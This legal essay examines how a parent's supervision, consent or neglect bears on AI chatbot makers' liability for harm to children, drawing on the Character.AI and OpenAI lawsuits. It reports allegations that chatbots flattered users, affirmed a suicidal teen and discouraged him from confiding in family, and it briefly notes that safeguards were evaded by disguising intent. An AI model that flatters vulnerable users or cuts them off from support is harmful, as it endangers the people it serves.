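A lighter works the same way for whoever picks it up, but an AI developer can apply different rules to different accounts. If it knows that a user is thirteen, it can restrict that account without restricting a novelist, who might otherwise complain that the chatbot refused to help with a violent scene. The burden on adults then comes mainly from mistakes about who is a child, and a developer that cites this burden would have to show how often it makes those mistakes.

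## When a parent's own failure ends or reduces the maker's liability

Even if a family proves that a chatbot was badly designed, the developer can argue that the parent's conduct was a superseding cause, which would end its liability, or that the parent was partly at fault, which may reduce it. Courts seldom accept the first argument if the developer could have foreseen the parent's lapse. The second works more often, but how much it reduces liability depends on the state and on whether the child or the parent is suing.

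### Two accidents with abandoned explosives

Charlie Copple, who was about ten, found some dynamite caps beside a railway track in Bauxite, Arkansas, on his way home from school. A mining company's foreman had probably thrown them there, thinking they were empty. Charlie played with them at home for about a week, and his mother put them away when he left them on the floor. He then took them to school and traded them to thirteen-year-old Jack Horton for some writing paper. One exploded while Jack was picking dirt out of it with a match, and he lost his hand.

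In *Pittsburg Reduction Company v. Horton* (1908), a jury awarded Jack $2,000, but Judge Hart overturned the verdict. Charlie's mother said she had not known what the caps were. Hart thought a family living near the mines would be familiar with explosives, and held that she had broken the causal connection by letting Charlie keep the caps. Jack recovered nothing, although the careless parent was Charlie's mother and not his own.

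Seven years later, in *Clark v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours Powder Co* (1915), the Supreme Court of Kansas decided a similar case the other way. An explosives company's agent had left about a quart of solidified glycerine beside an oil well. A young worker took it away to protect his workmates, and when his mother objected to having it at home, he hid it in the wall of an abandoned graveyard. Two years later some boys found it there, and it exploded when one of them hit it on a rock. The court held the company liable. The worker had not made the explosive more dangerous, and he lacked the skill to dispose of it safely.

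A parent who tries to supervise a child's chatbot use but does it badly is in much the same position as the Kansas worker. The Arkansas decision helps a developer more because it concerns a parent who let the danger continue, but modern courts have usually been more reluctant to relieve a company of liability.

### When responsibility shifts to someone else

Under the general rule in section 452 of the second Restatement, a company that carelessly creates a danger remains liable even if someone else fails to prevent the harm. Under the exception, its liability ends if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to that other person, because of the passage of time or for some other reason. Both appear in *Braun v. New Hope Township*, a South Dakota case in which the majority used the exception to clear two defendants after a township had put a warning sign back improperly. A dissenting judge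 thought the majority had misapplied it.

Comment f to the section lists what a court should consider:

- how great the danger is
- the character and position of the person who is supposed to take over
- what that person knows, and how likely they are to take proper care
- their relationship with the victim and with the company
- how much time has passed

The drafters did not think they could turn these factors into a firm rule. The exception applies only when "full responsibility for control of the situation" has passed to the other person.

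An industrial accident shows how hard that is to prove. Juana Balido lost three fingers and part of a fourth in 1965, when a moulding press closed on her hand. The maker had built the press in the early 1950s, and it could run with its safety gate slightly open. The maker later warned Balido's employer several times, including in two letters, that the press did not meet California's safety standards. It offered better safety devices for $500, with free installation, but the employer did not buy them.

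In *Balido v. Improved Machinery, Inc* (1972), the trial judge decided that the employer's inaction had ended the maker's liability. The California Court of Appeal disagreed and held that a jury should decide whether the maker could have foreseen that the owner of a second-hand press would ignore the letters rather than spend $500. The court distinguished two cases in which a chemical company had escaped liability by warning a processor that its product made cattle feed dangerous, because those cases involved no danger to human life.

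The court also discussed a 1946 Tennessee case that a developer would probably cite. Ford had discovered a faulty catch on the hoods of some cars and offered owners a free replacement. One owner refused, a later owner of that car had an accident, and the Tennessee court held that the refusal had ended Ford's liability. Ford could not fit the catch without the owner's cooperation, whereas a developer can change its model without asking any parent. This difference weakens the comparison between that owner and a parent who turns down free parental controls.

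A dissenting judge in Balido's case made a similar point about control in the maker's favour. The maker could not enter the factory or take the press back, so a warning was the only significant step it could take. The judge added that companies would have less reason to give such warnings if doing so didn't end liability. The second point is fair, although a warning can still help a developer in other ways.

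California's general test is more favourable to victims than section 452 might suggest. Under *Paverud v. Niagara Machine & Tool Works* (1987), another person's carelessness ordinarily does not end a company's liability if it was foreseeable, or if a reasonable person would not regard it as highly extraordinary. Carelessness can be extraordinary when the person knew of the danger. In 1936 California's highest court cleared a lumber company that had sold a defective plank, because the buyer knew about the defect and built a scaffold with it anyway. Later judges have treated that decision as exceptional. In *Paverud*, the 35 years between the making of a punch press and the accident did not shift responsibility as a matter of law, but the maker won a new trial because nobody had asked the jury about superseding cause.

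The rule about foreseeable lapses exists because the risk of a lapse is often what makes the company's conduct careless. If a design is unreasonable because parents will sometimes look away, the maker can hardly use such a lapse to escape liability.

A warning can even help prove that the company foresaw the problem. Enrique Chavez, a Los Angeles police officer, forgot that he had left a loaded Glock pistol in his truck and strapped his three-year-old son into the back without a child seat. The boy picked up the pistol and shot his father, who has been paraplegic since. Chavez had understood the manual's warning to keep guns away from children. But in *Chavez v. Glock* (2012), the California Court of Appeal would not rule that his conduct, even if criminal, cleared Glock of liability for any design defect. The judges cited Glock's own safety warnings as evidence that children do get hold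 of guns.

Chavez lost his failure-to-warn claim because he already knew the danger. He also could not claim that the pistol was less safe than buyers expected. The maker won for roughly that reason in the Maryland case about three-year-old Jordan Garris. But Chavez's design claim could still go to a jury under California's risk-utility test.

The third Restatement gives the parent's lapse even less weight. Under section 19, a company can be careless for failing to allow for other people's foreseeable carelessness. Under section 34, it is liable for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless, even if someone else's independent act also contributed. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, objected that this approach sees no special problem in cases where one person's wrong merely creates the opportunity for another's. Whether or not that objection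 is sound, a developer does more than create an opportunity if its chatbot is still talking to the child.

### A specific alert and a page of general terms

Suppose a mother receives an alert that her thirteen-year-old daughter has told a chatbot that she plans to hurt herself. The alert explains what to do. The mother reads it but does nothing for a week, and the girl is then badly hurt.

Several of the factors in comment f favour the developer. The mother knows about the specific danger, nobody has a closer relationship with the girl, and she can take away the phone and get help. A jury might well find a week of inaction extraordinary. But the danger is extremely grave, a week is a short time, and the developer knows at least as much about the conversation as the mother does. If the chatbot keeps encouraging the plan during that week, full control of the situation has not passed to the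 mother. The developer would have a much better argument if it had suspended the account and the mother had restored her daughter's access.

A father who accepted the terms of use when his son joined is in a very different position. The terms state that answers may be inaccurate or unsuitable and that parents are responsible for their children's use. They don't inform him of any particular danger, and the developer has no good reason to expect him to act on them. A great many parents would never check the chatbot, so his failure to do so is neither unforeseeable nor extraordinary. The sentence making him responsible also gives him no new means of control.

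### Suicide as a later act

When a child dies by suicide, the developer may argue that the child's own act broke the chain of causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary choice for which nobody else was liable, with narrow exceptions. In Washington State, the rule goes back to a 1930 case about a man who took his own life after a taxi severely injured him. His widow could recover damages only if his injuries had caused delirium or an uncontrollable impulse. In 1971, an appeals court in the same state declined to apply this rule to a hospital that knew a patient was at risk of suicide, because that knowledge created a duty to protect the patient.

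The Washington Supreme Court took up the question again in February 2026, in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* The families of four people aged 17 to 27 alleged that Amazon kept selling a product after learning that people were using it to end their lives. A lower appeals court had thrown the cases out, but the Supreme Court reinstated them. It held that suicide is not a superseding cause as a matter of law and that a jury should decide whether Amazon could have foreseen these deaths.

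The judges ruled before hearing any evidence, so they had to assume that the families' allegations were true, and Amazon can still raise other defences. Reed Smith's *Scott if that isn't superseding cause then we don't know what is*, a commentary from a law firm that defends companies, argues that these customers had researched and planned their deaths, and that such a deliberate act should have ended the case.

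That criticism seems weaker when the person who died was a child who had been confiding in the product. A developer whose systems have detected a child talking about self-harm is closer to the hospital than to the taxi company, since it knew about the risk before the later failure. That knowledge would also make it harder to call the child's conduct unforeseeable misuse, a defence OpenAI has raised in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine.

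### Dividing $10 million

If the developer is still liable, a jury may divide the fault between the developer and the parent. How much the developer then pays depends on whether liability is joint or several. Under joint liability, the injured person can collect the full damages from any one wrongdoer, while under several liability each wrongdoer pays only its own share.

California has applied different rules to economic and non-economic loss since voters approved Civil Code section 1431.2 in 1986. The statute makes each defendant liable for non-economic loss, such as pain and grief, only in proportion to its fault. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Rashidi v. Moser*.

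Suppose a jury sets the damages at $10 million and puts 70 per cent of the fault on the developer and 30 per cent on the mother. For the California figures, assume that $4 million of the loss is economic and $6 million is non-economic. The developer would pay:

| Rule | If the injured child sues | If the mother sues over the child's death |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $10 million | $7 million |
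| Several liability | $7 million | $7 million |
| California's mixed rule | $8.2 million | $7 million |

The California figure for the child is the full $4 million of economic loss plus 70 per cent of the $6 million. The mother gets $7 million under every rule because her own fault reduces her claim. Some states are harsher. In 2013, West Virginia barred claimants from recovering anything if their own fault equalled or exceeded everyone else's combined, so a mother who bore half the fault would have lost her whole claim.

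A father who had done nothing wrong would generally be in the child's position. A Washington statute, for example, prevents courts from charging one spouse's fault to the other. But California's rule would help him less than it helps an injured child, because most of a bereaved parent's loss is grief and lost companionship. If only $500,000 of his $10 million loss were economic, he would collect $7.15 million from the developer.

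California does not treat a parent's negligence as the child's own, but the child may still lose the parent's share of the non-economic damages. This may be true even if the child could not sue the parent. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court described its earlier ruling that the maker of a harvesting machine could reduce what it owed an injured farm worker by proving that his employer had been careless, even though the employer was immune from a lawsuit.

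Graham (2020) reports in *The California Supreme Court holds intentional tortfeasors cannot hide behind Proposition 51* that people who commit intentional wrongs cannot use the several-only rule. A family that proved a developer had deliberately concealed a danger might therefore collect the full $10 million for the child.

### When a child cannot sue a parent

Parental immunity bars children from suing their parents for certain kinds of harm. It began with an 1891 Mississippi decision against a daughter whose mother had wrongly confined her in an asylum, and judges defended it as a way to keep peace in families. Most states have since narrowed or abolished it. California abolished it, while others allow claims over car accidents or deliberate harm but not over everyday decisions about raising a child.

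Under joint liability, a developer that paid a child the full $10 million would normally seek the mother's $3 million share from her. If the family shares its money, it would then end up with $7 million, the same as under several liability. Parental immunity blocks the developer's claim against the mother, because a parent who is not liable to the child has no shared debt to contribute to.

*Landis v. Hearthmark, LLC* (2013) shows what parental immunity does not rule out. A seven-year-old boy asked his mother if he could roast a marshmallow, then went down to the fireplace alone. His parents had left fire-starter gel within his reach, although the bottle had a warning to keep it away from children. He sprayed the gel on wood he thought was cold, the bottle exploded, and he suffered burns over 65 per cent of his body.

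The companies could also argue that the parents misused the gel by storing it there, or that their conduct was an intervening cause. Neither argument would be easy to win outright. An intervening cause had to be the only legal cause of the injury, and whether the gel was reasonably safe depended on how the boy used it, not where his parents kept it. The court had already decided in 1996 that parents who sue over a child's death are responsible for their own negligence.

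Washington's highest court reached a very different result in *Smelser v. Paul*. Two-year-old Derrick Smelser was playing in the driveway when his father's girlfriend ran him over with her truck. The father was at home but did not see it happen. A jury assigned half the fault to the father, and because Derrick could not collect from him, the trial judge cut the boy's damages in half. The higher court restored the full amount. It reasoned that in Washington "it is not a tort to be a bad, or even neglectful, parent", so a jury could not assign the father any fault for poor supervision. The dissenting judge thought that both adults were plainly at fault and that the real issue was who should bear the cost of the father's immunity.

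In Washington, the developer in the example would probably owe the injured child all $10 million if the mother's only failure was poor supervision. The developer might argue that she did more than supervise poorly, because she gave her daughter the product. That argument may not help much, since the court's examples of parenting that creates no liability included letting a child with poor eyesight ride a motorbike.

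### What a parent can agree to in advance

A parent's acceptance of the terms of use can be evidence that the parent knew about a danger, but only if the terms described it. Anita Reyes's mother signed a form before her daughter's polio vaccination, but the form did not protect the vaccine's maker because it contained no warning.

Some terms go further and purport to waive the right to sue before anyone is hurt. State courts disagree about whether a parent can waive a child's future claim. The best arguments for allowing it are that parents already make binding decisions for their children, including about medical treatment, and that volunteers might stop running youth activities if waivers had no effect. These arguments are much less persuasive when the waiver protects a company selling a product. It would also be strange for a state to prevent a mother's carelessness from reducing her child's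 damages but let her give up the whole claim by ticking a box.

An arbitration clause is easier to defend than a waiver, because the child keeps the claim and loses only the right to have a court decide it. A court that refuses to enforce a parent's waiver may therefore still enforce the parent's agreement to arbitrate. This could help a developer, since judges often leave the parent's share of the blame to a jury, while an arbitrator would decide it in private. But if a thirteen-year-old opened the account alone, the developer has only the child's agreement, and American law generally allows minors to cancel their contracts.

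## How the parent's role is argued in chatbot and social media lawsuits

Courts have begun to rule on lawsuits over chatbots and children, but mostly on whether a case may go ahead, not who was at fault. The most detailed ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to chatbot characters, along with its founders and Google. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims continue in an *Order* (2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint is true, so the facts below are Garcia's allegations, not the court's findings.

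### What Sewell's parents noticed and did

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was fourteen and it was rated for ages 12 and over. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. As his schoolwork and mental health declined, his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist, who didn't know he used Character.AI, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with his favourite character, and took his own life.

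These parents did much of what a developer could reasonably ask of them. They saw that something was wrong, got professional help and removed the device, but they did not know the cause. The therapist, who resembles the doctor in the learned intermediary rule far more closely than a parent does, also looked for the cause in the wrong place. Maxine Cornish's doctors were in a similar position before anyone told them that her arthritis drug could damage her eyes.

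A defendant could argue that the parents should have hidden the phone better. That argument might reduce Garcia's own damages, but a teenager finding a confiscated phone is not extraordinary, so it would probably not be a superseding cause.

### An argument about the mother's habits

The defendants challenged the failure-to-warn claim by pointing to Garcia's conduct as a parent. They said she had not alleged that she restricted or monitored Sewell's use of technology, used parental controls, or routinely read software warnings. On their argument, the lack of a warning made no difference if she would have ignored one.

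The judge agreed that, under Florida law, a claimant who did not read a product's warning, or who already knew about the danger, cannot show that a poor warning caused the harm. But the judge knew of no authority requiring a claimant to plead a history of heeding warnings. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app and sought more help if she had known its dangers, which was enough at this stage.

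At trial Garcia would have needed evidence, and the confiscation of Sewell's phone would have been a good start. Like Cheryl Ayers's keeping bathroom cleansers on a high shelf, it suggests how the family treated things it believed to be harmful. The defence could also have used it, because Sewell got the phone back. Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that a parent who knew about the app could have kept him away from it.

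The defendants' argument about Garcia's habits concerned causation, not whether they had discharged their duty by warning her. Neither the learned intermediary rule nor the sophisticated user defence appears in that order or in the later order that brought the California cases against OpenAI together, so neither court treated the parent of an AI user as a doctor or an expert buyer.

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. The judge agreed that controlling an app is not like a hospital's custody of a patient, but found another basis for a duty. By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Florida law therefore required them "either to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken" to protect others. A developer could not meet the second option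 just by warning parents, because seeing that someone takes precautions demands more than telling them about a risk. Similarly, Wyeth had to make sure that its vaccine warning reached families.

The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the conduct was not outrageous enough in law. Even if it had been, it was directed at her son, Sewell, and she was not present. She had not known about the conversations, which weakened this claim but supported her failure-to-warn claim.

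### Is a chatbot a product?

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ended the strict liability claims. Courts had already split on the same question about social media. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited two 2023 decisions from California, one by a state judge who thought Facebook was more like a service and one by a federal judge who compared some features of social media platforms to physical goods.

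Judge Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

This distinction is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to what the model says. Suppose a family claims that a developer trained its chatbot to agree with users, and that the chatbot therefore agreed with a child who wanted to die. The developer will argue that the reply is expression, and the family will argue that the tendency to agree is a design choice. The order helps the family somewhat, because the court treated mannerisms such as stuttering and sounds like "Uhm" as design, even though they are also text that the model produces. The court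 did not decide how much of a model's other behaviour counts as design. If courts define design narrowly, strict liability would cover the settings around a chatbot but not the harmful replies, and families would have to rely on negligence for those.

The First Amendment raises a similar problem. The defendants argued that it barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls that analysis cursory. The issue is also contested in a federal case, covered in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband.

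The ruling also matters to companies that supply models to others. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and provided computing services tailored to it, and the judge held that these allegations were enough for a claim against Google as a component maker. A developer that supplies a model for a teddy bear and helps the toy company integrate it could face the same argument.

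None of these points reached a jury. Character.AI settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The order is one federal trial judge's reading of Florida law, and it does not bind courts in California, where most of the private suits described below are pending. The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind may give claimants false hope.

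### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Adam Raine took his own life at sixteen in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn, as well as claims for wrongful death and unfair competition.

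According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines' complaint also alleges that ChatGPT cultivated a relationship with Adam "while drawing him away from his real-life support system". His parents' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family. If a jury believed this, OpenAI would have great difficulty arguing that it had reasonably relied on the family to notice the danger, because its own product would have helped keep them unaware of it.

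OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's position that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. The filing made several points, and this table matches each to a different legal argument. The matching is an interpretation, since lawyers often plead such points together.

| OpenAI's point | Legal argument it supports | Effect if a jury accepts it |
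|---|---|---|
| Adam lacked the parental consent that users under 18 need | Unauthorised use, a form of misuse | Could defeat or reduce the claims |
| He used ChatGPT for a forbidden purpose and got round its safeguards | Misuse, or Adam's own comparative fault | Could defeat or reduce the claims |
| ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times | Adequate warning and reasonable care | Weakens the warning and negligence claims |
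| He said that people he trusted had ignored his appeals | Superseding cause, or other people's comparative fault | Ends liability or reduces it |
| He had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT | No causation | Defeats the claims if ChatGPT was not a substantial factor |

The consent rule seems to be OpenAI's weakest point. Radio Royal, carrying a Sky News report, says OpenAI argued that Adam should not have been using ChatGPT without permission from a parent or guardian. But a company can easily foresee that sixteen-year-olds will open accounts without asking. The argument also undermines any claim that OpenAI relied on his parents. If nobody asked them, they never weighed the risks or agreed to supervise, so they were no more an intermediary than a doctor who has never met the patient.

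The misuse argument is stronger if Adam hid what he was doing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. A developer can't stop every determined user, and a jury might think its safeguards were reasonable even though they failed. The family replies that OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. A jury would have to decide how much effort it took to get around the safeguards. If a frightened teenager could do it with a simple excuse, that would be evidence of poor design.

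OpenAI's best evidence of care is its figure of more than 100 referrals. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted individuals. Unlike most product labels, these messages went to the person at risk at the moment of danger. But they also suggest that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The record of repeated warnings therefore makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

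These messages went to Adam, not to his parents. In the passages that journalists quoted, OpenAI did not say it had warned Matthew or Maria Raine about anything. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI announced parental controls after the lawsuit, so it could hardly blame the Raines for not using them.

OpenAI came closest to blaming the family when it stated that Adam had reached out to people, "including trusted persons in his life", and had said that they ignored him. This account comes from what Adam told a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what anyone else knew, and the passage does not identify his parents as among those people. A jury would need to know whom he approached, what he said, and whether they could have understood it as a cry for help. It would also need to consider the family's allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to them. Over several months, ChatGPT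 could have encouraged him to talk to other people in some conversations and discouraged him in others.

OpenAI argues in its filing that Adam's misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part", to the extent that anything about the death had a "cause". This wording allows either a complete or a partial defence. OpenAI would not be liable if the misuse were the whole cause. If it were only part of the cause, a jury would divide the fault, and any share it assigned to his parents would reduce their own claims.

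Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise a difficult question about causation, but they don't necessarily excuse OpenAI, because its negligence need only have been a substantial factor in his death. Bloomberg Law reports that Adam had told ChatGPT about those thoughts, so the chatbot had information about his vulnerability, whatever his parents knew.

Arguing about a parent's role exposes the family's private life. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its response includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", which it considers necessary because the complaint quoted only selected chats. It filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them secret. OpenAI could have consulted those transcripts while Adam was alive, but nothing in the reported filing suggests his parents had seen them.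 A jury comparing what each side should have noticed would have to consider that difference.

### The coordinated cases in California

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, lists twelve lawsuits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen, perhaps because it counted a case that the claimants' lawyers had submitted but the judge declined to include for lack of proper notice. The total has probably risen. After the order, OpenAI said the claimants' lawyers had told it that more filings were on the way, and lawyers expected four cases from October to join.

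OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while Adam's father and a bank suing in another of them opposed it. The claimants who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case. It probably will on general questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but a parent's role is much harder to decide for all the cases at once. Several claimants, including Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, are suing over harm to themselves, so their cases do not depend on how well a parent supervised a child. Others, such as Cedric Lacey, are suing both for themselves and on behalf of a relative who died, so a jury's view of the family's conduct could affect one claim but not the other.

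The February order also paused all challenges to the claimants' pleadings until a new judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers in August, and that the litigation also named Microsoft by then. Neither the order nor the approval resolved whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

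The answer will affect more than strict liability. The claimants complain about ChatGPT's persistent memory, humanlike manner, tendency to affirm users' emotions, and constant availability, which they say can displace human relationships. Under Judge Conway's approach, most of these look like design choices. If the California court agreed, a warning to parents would be only one piece of evidence about whether OpenAI should have designed those features differently.

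### A family that saw nothing wrong

The family of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Rabieh, Lebanon, filed one of the October 2026 suits after his death. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law say he was at the top of his class and had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

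If this account is accurate, it gives little support to the argument that a parent should have noticed. Sewell's parents saw him withdraw, but Mathias's father would have seen a bright boy who had taken up painting and was interested in Greek philosophy, which most parents would welcome. Even a parent who glanced at the chats might have seen nothing alarming, and one who had been warned to look for talk of self-harm could have missed the conversations that mattered.

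OpenAI may use the same facts to argue that if nobody close to Mathias could see the danger, it could not have foreseen it either. But unlike the father, OpenAI had a system that took part in every exchange and could track how the subject developed. Experts would need to address whether a reasonable developer would have recognised the pattern. A family that relies on the absence of warning signs will need that evidence, because the police finding of no other cause does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

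### When reassuring parents becomes the accusation

State governments have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and many identical passages. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. To varying degrees, they emphasise what it told parents and the risks to children.

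In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by responding "Not so" to a statement on OpenAI's web page about parental controls. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Nine state courts may now separately consider many of the same claims, all of which remain allegations.

In these suits, a developer's statements to parents may create liability instead of limiting it. For example, a company's page for parents might say that its safeguards protect teenagers from conversations about self-harm. If a child is hurt, the company may cite the page to show that it kept parents informed. A state can cite the same page as a false promise if internal tests had found that the safeguards failed in long conversations. The child's mother can say that she supervised less because the page reassured her, much as the words "pure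 and gentle" on the baby oil bottle reassured parents. That makes her lapse more foreseeable and less blameworthy.

The states say that OpenAI's 12+ and 13+ age ratings helped create a false impression of safety. An age rating is a poor warning, and a parent may well read it as an assurance that the product suits a child of that age.

A parent's carelessness is also a weaker defence when a state sues. Garcia's claim under Florida's law on deceptive practices required her to allege that the deception had affected Sewell. A state that sues over misleading statements to the public usually does not have to prove that a particular parent believed them, so whether that parent read emails or checked a phone matters much less. But penalties normally go to the state, so a child who has been hurt would still need a separate claim, in which the parent's conduct could matter again.

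Silence invites failure-to-warn claims, so it would be a mistake for developers to respond to these suits by telling parents as little as possible, though lawyers might advise it. An accurate statement that safeguards can fail in long conversations, and that a child may then receive dangerous encouragement, is harder to call deceptive and more useful as a warning. The company would still have to explain why it offered the product to children when its safeguards could fail this way.

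### What carries over from social media

The states borrowed much of this approach from their lawsuits against social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the allegations resemble claims that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled in August 2026. These allegations include manipulating young users to keep them engaged and collecting children's data without proper consent. In the chatbot cases, the states allege that companies manipulate users through flattery and imitated emotion.

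Stan puts the social media verdicts at $375 million as of June 2026. The sum shows that juries will hold technology companies liable for large amounts, but it is poor evidence of how they judge parents. A jury can find against a company without deciding that the family supervised well, and a case brought by a state may not involve a particular family.

Chatbot companies may also lack a defence that social media companies have relied on. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, and Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. A social media company can also say that it and the parent were both trying to protect a child from strangers, but a company whose own chatbot produces the harmful messages is asking the parent to protect the child from something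 the company can change itself.

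## How legislatures divide the duty between parents and developers

After a child has been hurt, a court decides what the parent and the company should each have done, but a legislature can settle some of this beforehand. Lawmakers have mainly required companies to give notice, get a parent's consent, design the product more safely, or keep children out. Many statutes combine these approaches, so the table sorts each example by its main requirement.

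| Approach | Example | What the parent has to do | What the company has to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | California's SB 243 | Read the notice, if the parent ever sees it | Display it, and respond to signs of self-harm | In force |
| Consent | Federal children's privacy law | Approve the collection of a young child's data | Ask first | In force |
| Design duty | California's Adam's Law | Nothing, unless the parent wants to loosen the default settings | Build in protections for minors | Most duties start in July 2027 |
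| Prohibition | The GUARD Act, a federal bill | Nothing | Keep minors away from AI companions | Not enacted |

### A notice that parents may never see

SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots too.

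*Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as reprinted by LegiScan, requires a company to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The company must tell "a user", who may well be the child, but doesn't have to contact a parent. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the law sets no form or timing for this notice. A company could comply by putting the sentence on its sign-up screen, even if no parent ever saw it.

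The notice would do very little to protect a company in a tort case. It is even vaguer than the furniture polish label, "may be harmful if swallowed," because it doesn't mention any harm. The legislature also anticipated the argument that compliance is enough, making the statute's duties "cumulative" to those under other law and providing that they do not relieve a company of any other duty.

The rest of SB 243 is more useful because it requires companies to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever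 is greater, plus lawyers' fees.

These duties have two gaps. The rules for minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, so a company that never asks may owe less than one that does. The self-harm protocol depends on what the user says. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that California's law and a similar New York law cover only expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not distress that emerges gradually.

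Their experiment suggests that the second gap is large. They gave six models the same five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either in one message or spread over a long everyday conversation. Four of the models met the standards of mental health support workers in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the signs were in one message, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were spread out. The two Claude models met the standards in 59 to 87 per cent of conversations with the signs spread out. The scenarios were not specifically about children, but the problem resembles the one in Mathias Habib's case, where the family describes conversations about philosophy.

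### What a parent consents to

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The law applies to services directed at children, and to other services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13.

This consent is about data. A father who lets a company store his daughter's messages has not agreed that its chatbot may encourage her to hurt herself, and the consent form may not have mentioned that possibility. The Act's consent rule also applies only to children under 13, so it would not have covered Sewell Setzer, Mathias Habib or Adam Raine.

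Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app. This approval gives parents some of the control over access that doctors have over prescription drugs. But a parent may know only the app's name, description and age rating, and a child can often reach the same chatbot through a web browser. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Texas law on First Amendment grounds, and the state appealed.

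California's Digital Age Assurance Act uses app stores differently. The phone's operating system collects the user's age during account setup, and apps receive only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats a developer that receives this signal as actually knowing the user's age range. That could matter in a tort case, because the developer could no longer claim it mistook a thirteen-year-old for an adult.

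Legislators can also combine consent with liability. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes broad age limits, describes a New York bill that would have required a parent's consent for companion chatbots. The bill would also have made companies strictly liable if they did not follow the safety measures and a minor then harmed themselves. Under such a law, a parent's consent would not excuse a company that ignored the other safeguards.

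### Settings that stay on unless a parent changes them

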